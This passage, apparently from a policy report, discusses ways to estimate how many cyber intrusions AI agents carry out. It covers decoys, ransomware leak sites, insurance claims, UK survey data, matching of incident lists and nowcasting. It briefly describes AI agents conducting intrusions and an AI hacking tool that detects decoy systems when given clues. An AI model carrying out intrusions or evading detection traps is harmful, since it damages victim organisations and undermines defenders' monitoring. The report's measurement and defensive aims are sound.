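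These experiments did not count real attackers, and a model outside the 15 would be harder to identify. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that recognised open-source decoys 97 percent of the time when its instructions listed the clues, and 19 percent of the time when they did not. An attacker who has already chosen a particular bank also has no reason to visit a decoy.

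#### Leak sites and insurance claims

Ransomware gangs run leak sites to pressure victims (Müller and Yannikos, *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, 2026). Curated Intel's *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022) shows that these sites can leave out many victims. The Avaddon gang had published data from 182 victims when it shut down in 2021 and handed over 2,934 decryption keys. If each key belonged to a different victim, as reported, the site had listed about 6 percent of the gang's victims.

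That assumption may not hold for every gang. *Lockbit, a study in public health* raises the possibility that the public figures for the LockBit gang covered as little as a quarter of its attacks, or that LockBit had made more than one key per victim. Leak sites are still useful alongside other lists, because they name organizations that may have told nobody. They rarely help show whether the gang used AI.

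Insurance claims would be a useful addition because insurers often pay for the forensic investigation and may see its results. But claims include only losses that insured companies ask their insurers to cover. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from DSIT, the British government's technology department, found that 47 percent of British businesses have some insurance against cyber risks. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, the typical cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95 percent put it at £4,000 or less. If every policy had a £5,000 deductible, insurers would hear about very few of these incidents. A company might also make no claim for a stolen product design if it could not put a price on the design.

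### Asking a representative sample

A survey can reach organizations that told no authority about an intrusion. Interviewers for the British survey questioned businesses and charities between August and December 2025. They found that 43 percent of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Of those businesses, 40 percent had reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organization, compared with 36 percent of the charities that had identified a breach or attack.

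These figures do not mean that 60 percent of British businesses conceal intrusions, because just over half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. Much phishing fails, and few people would report a deceptive email that nobody answered. A report made "outside the organization" also did not necessarily go to the police or a regulator. DSIT warns that the survey misses attacks that organizations did not notice or would not admit to.

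Serious intrusions are too rare for a survey of ordinary size to track AI use. Only 3 percent of businesses had been the victim of a cyber crime other than phishing. If AI agents carried out a tenth of those crimes, a survey of 2,000 businesses would include about 6 victims on average. If the true number then doubled, the next survey would include about 12, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Most of the victims also would not know that an agent was responsible.

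### Detecting a doubling within a year

The best estimate would combine matched lists from regulators, AI developers and security firms, a random sample of intrusions that investigators examine closely, and a fixed set of decoys.

Matching the lists would give an estimate of the total, but a reliable estimate needs enough cases. If a regulator had 80 cases, a developer had 60 and 5 were on both lists, the estimate would be 960. With 3 on both it would be 1,600, and with 8 it would be 600. The Dutch lists contained only 145 attacks on large and medium companies after four years, so a small country probably could not track AI-assisted intrusions this way by itself, though the EU or the United States might be able to.

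To check whether investigators had simply become more likely to look for AI, a team could choose 300 reported intrusions at random each year and examine them all by the same method. If it found AI use in 30 one year and 60 the next, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But attackers might have become better or worse at hiding their traces, so the team should also re-examine some old cases with its newest methods.

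Decoys would give the earliest warning. If AI agents' share of attacks on decoys rose sharply over three months, officials would have a reason to look for the same change in the reports without waiting for the year to end.

The most recent year is hard to compare with earlier ones because companies may discover breaches months or years after they happen. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) uses a method from insurance to estimate how many reports are still to come. In the simplest version, if 60 percent of a year's breaches normally come to light by the following March, and 300 have done so, the total should be about 500. But if a new law had raised that share to 80 percent, the total would be about 375. The estimate leaves out breaches that victims never notice or never report.

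Most of this system does not exist yet. CISA's voluntary form has no question about attackers' use of AI, and developers' public reports usually leave out victims' names, so outsiders cannot match them with victims' incident reports. There is also no baseline, and if regulators and developers started matching their lists in January 2027, they could not compare two full years until early 2029.

They could start without showing each other their lists. Each could use the same secret key to turn every victim's web address into a code, and an independent body without the key could count the codes that appear on both lists. It would learn the size of the overlap, which is all the formula needs, but not the victims' names.
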